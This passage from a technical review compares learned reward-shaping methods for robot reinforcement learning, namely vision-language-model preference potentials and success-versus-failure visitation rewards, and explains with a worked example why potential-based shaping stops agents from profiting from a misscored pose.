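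Krack and colleagues also tested the model on closing a drawer after training it only on opening one. It ordered 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 93% on familiar tasks. Much of this drop came from the test, because the hand-written reward for closing was nearly always zero during random movement, while the model gave graded scores. On expert attempts, the model's rank correlation with the true reward was still fairly good at 0.72, down from 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

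They then used the score as a potential to train agents on eight of the familiar tasks. Agents solved a few tasks with the success-or-failure reward alone, but needed the model's score or the simulator's hand-written reward for most. None of the rewards enabled agents to solve an assembly task. The results show that images can contain enough information for a useful shaping reward. But the model learned to score progress from rewards people had written for the same tasks, so in these experiments it still depended on hand-written shaping.

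### Asking a vision-language model which image is better

Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from a vision-language model's choices between pairs of images. Their method needs a short description of the goal but no hand-written reward. They map the learned score to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by 0.9, which keeps the potential below the success reward of 1.

They measured how often the model's answers agreed with true distances in the simulator. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

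| Task | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 75.3 |
| Turning on a stove burner | 70.2 |
| Flipping a light switch | 60.4 |
| Pressing a button | 59.4 |
| Opening a window | 54.7 |
| Opening a door | 48.5 |
| Opening a drawer | 47.7 |

Some of these rates are no better than guessing, but shaping still sped up learning on all seven tasks, though only slightly for the door and drawer. On the button task, where accuracy was 59.4%, shaping led to the best policy faster than a hand-written reward based on exact positions.

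The type of error helps to explain this. On the button, window, door and drawer tasks, the model usually chose whichever image came second, in one case 94% of the time. The program shows images in random order, so this bias favours each image equally often. It weakens the signal without consistently misleading the agent, and any real preference that remains can accumulate over many answers.

Müller and Kudenko controlled the accuracy of the answers in the test that included the always-wrong answers described earlier. Learning generally became faster as accuracy rose, with clear improvements from 60% upward. Five answers per round gave the poorest results, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

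The main drawback is computing time. The two vision-language models used had 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. But the method learns its potential function during training, so a good hand-written reward will usually be faster from the start.

### Comparing successful and failed attempts

The models described so far score how an image looks. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead score each step by whether attempts that included it went on to succeed. Their reward for taking action a in state s at step h is

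r = r_out + λ × clip(log(w⁺/w⁻)).

Here r_out is the usual reward for success, w⁺ is the share of successful attempts that had this state and action at step h, and w⁻ is the same share for failed attempts. λ scales the bonus, and "clip" keeps the logarithm between −β and β. If a state and action occur at step h in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the bonus before scaling is log 3, or about 1.1, and reversing the shares makes it about −1.1.

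A robot never sees exactly the same image twice, so in practice a network learns to tell steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones. If training weights both groups equally, the network should give the step above a probability of 0.75 of coming from a success. Dividing that by 0.25, the probability that it came from a failure, gives the ratio of 3 without estimating either share. The program retrains the network as new attempts come in.

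This reward does not come from a potential, but Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises it also maximises success, provided that actions always have the same result, because an agent that has succeeded from a state once can then do so again. When results are random, a poor action that happened to succeed the few times the agent tried it would receive the largest possible bonus. The proof also assumes exact counts for each step, while the experiments used one network for all steps. With a shared network, an agent could in principle collect bonuses by lingering in a promising position.

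Tsao and colleagues did not find that this reduced final performance. They fine-tuned pretrained policies on 16 simulated kitchen tasks with camera images, and average success passed 80% in every kitchen. Depending on the training method and kitchen, their agents either needed at most half as many steps as agents with other rewards or reached a much higher success rate. The other rewards included progress scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general vision-language model, which they could afford to test in only part of the experiment. On three tasks in another kitchen simulator, their agents reached about 90% success, while agents with the other rewards did not improve.

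The experiments also included fine-tuning a policy on a real robot arm to put a toy corncob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. The policy exceeded 80% success on all three tasks, but with only the success reward it failed to improve on the first two. A pretrained policy that sometimes succeeds may therefore still need more than a success reward to learn which of its actions mattered.

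Failed attempts provided useful information, since learning slowed when Tsao and colleagues mixed successful attempts into the examples of failure. The only new information the method needs is a judgement of whether an attempt succeeded, which a person supplied in the real-robot tests. But it cannot start without successes, so the team had to supply 200 demonstrations for a policy that began with a 0% success rate.

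### What the potential-based form protects against

Krack et al. and Müller and Kudenko used their learned scores as potentials, whereas Singh et al. used theirs as the whole reward, a difference that matters when a score is wrong.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to a pose in which the gripper hides an empty target, and 0.2 to the neighbouring poses. If the agent receives the score directly as reward, it earns 0.9 at every step it holds the pose, or 90 over 100 steps before discounting, which is far more than a single success reward of 1. If the score is used as a potential instead, with γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.2, or about 0.69, for moving into the pose. It then loses 0.009 at each further step there and about 0.70 when it leaves. The agent gains nothing overall, so the wrong score may draw it to the pose for a while but cannot make the pose its best choice.

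Müller and Kudenko's comparison of potential-based shaping with direct use of the scores supports this. On the door and drawer tasks, where the answers were no better than guessing, using the scores directly lowered returns below those of agents with only the success reward, while potential-based shaping did not.

The protection covers only the shaping reward. In both studies of learned potentials, the simulator detected success without error, but a robot outside a simulator may have to rely on a camera-based classifier, as HIL-SERL does. If the classifier labels an image a success when the gripper is hiding an empty target, the mistake becomes part of the task reward, and potential-based shaping will preserve whatever policy exploits it. Since false successes do much more harm than missed ones, a designer with few human labels should use them first to check the images that the classifier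 accepts.
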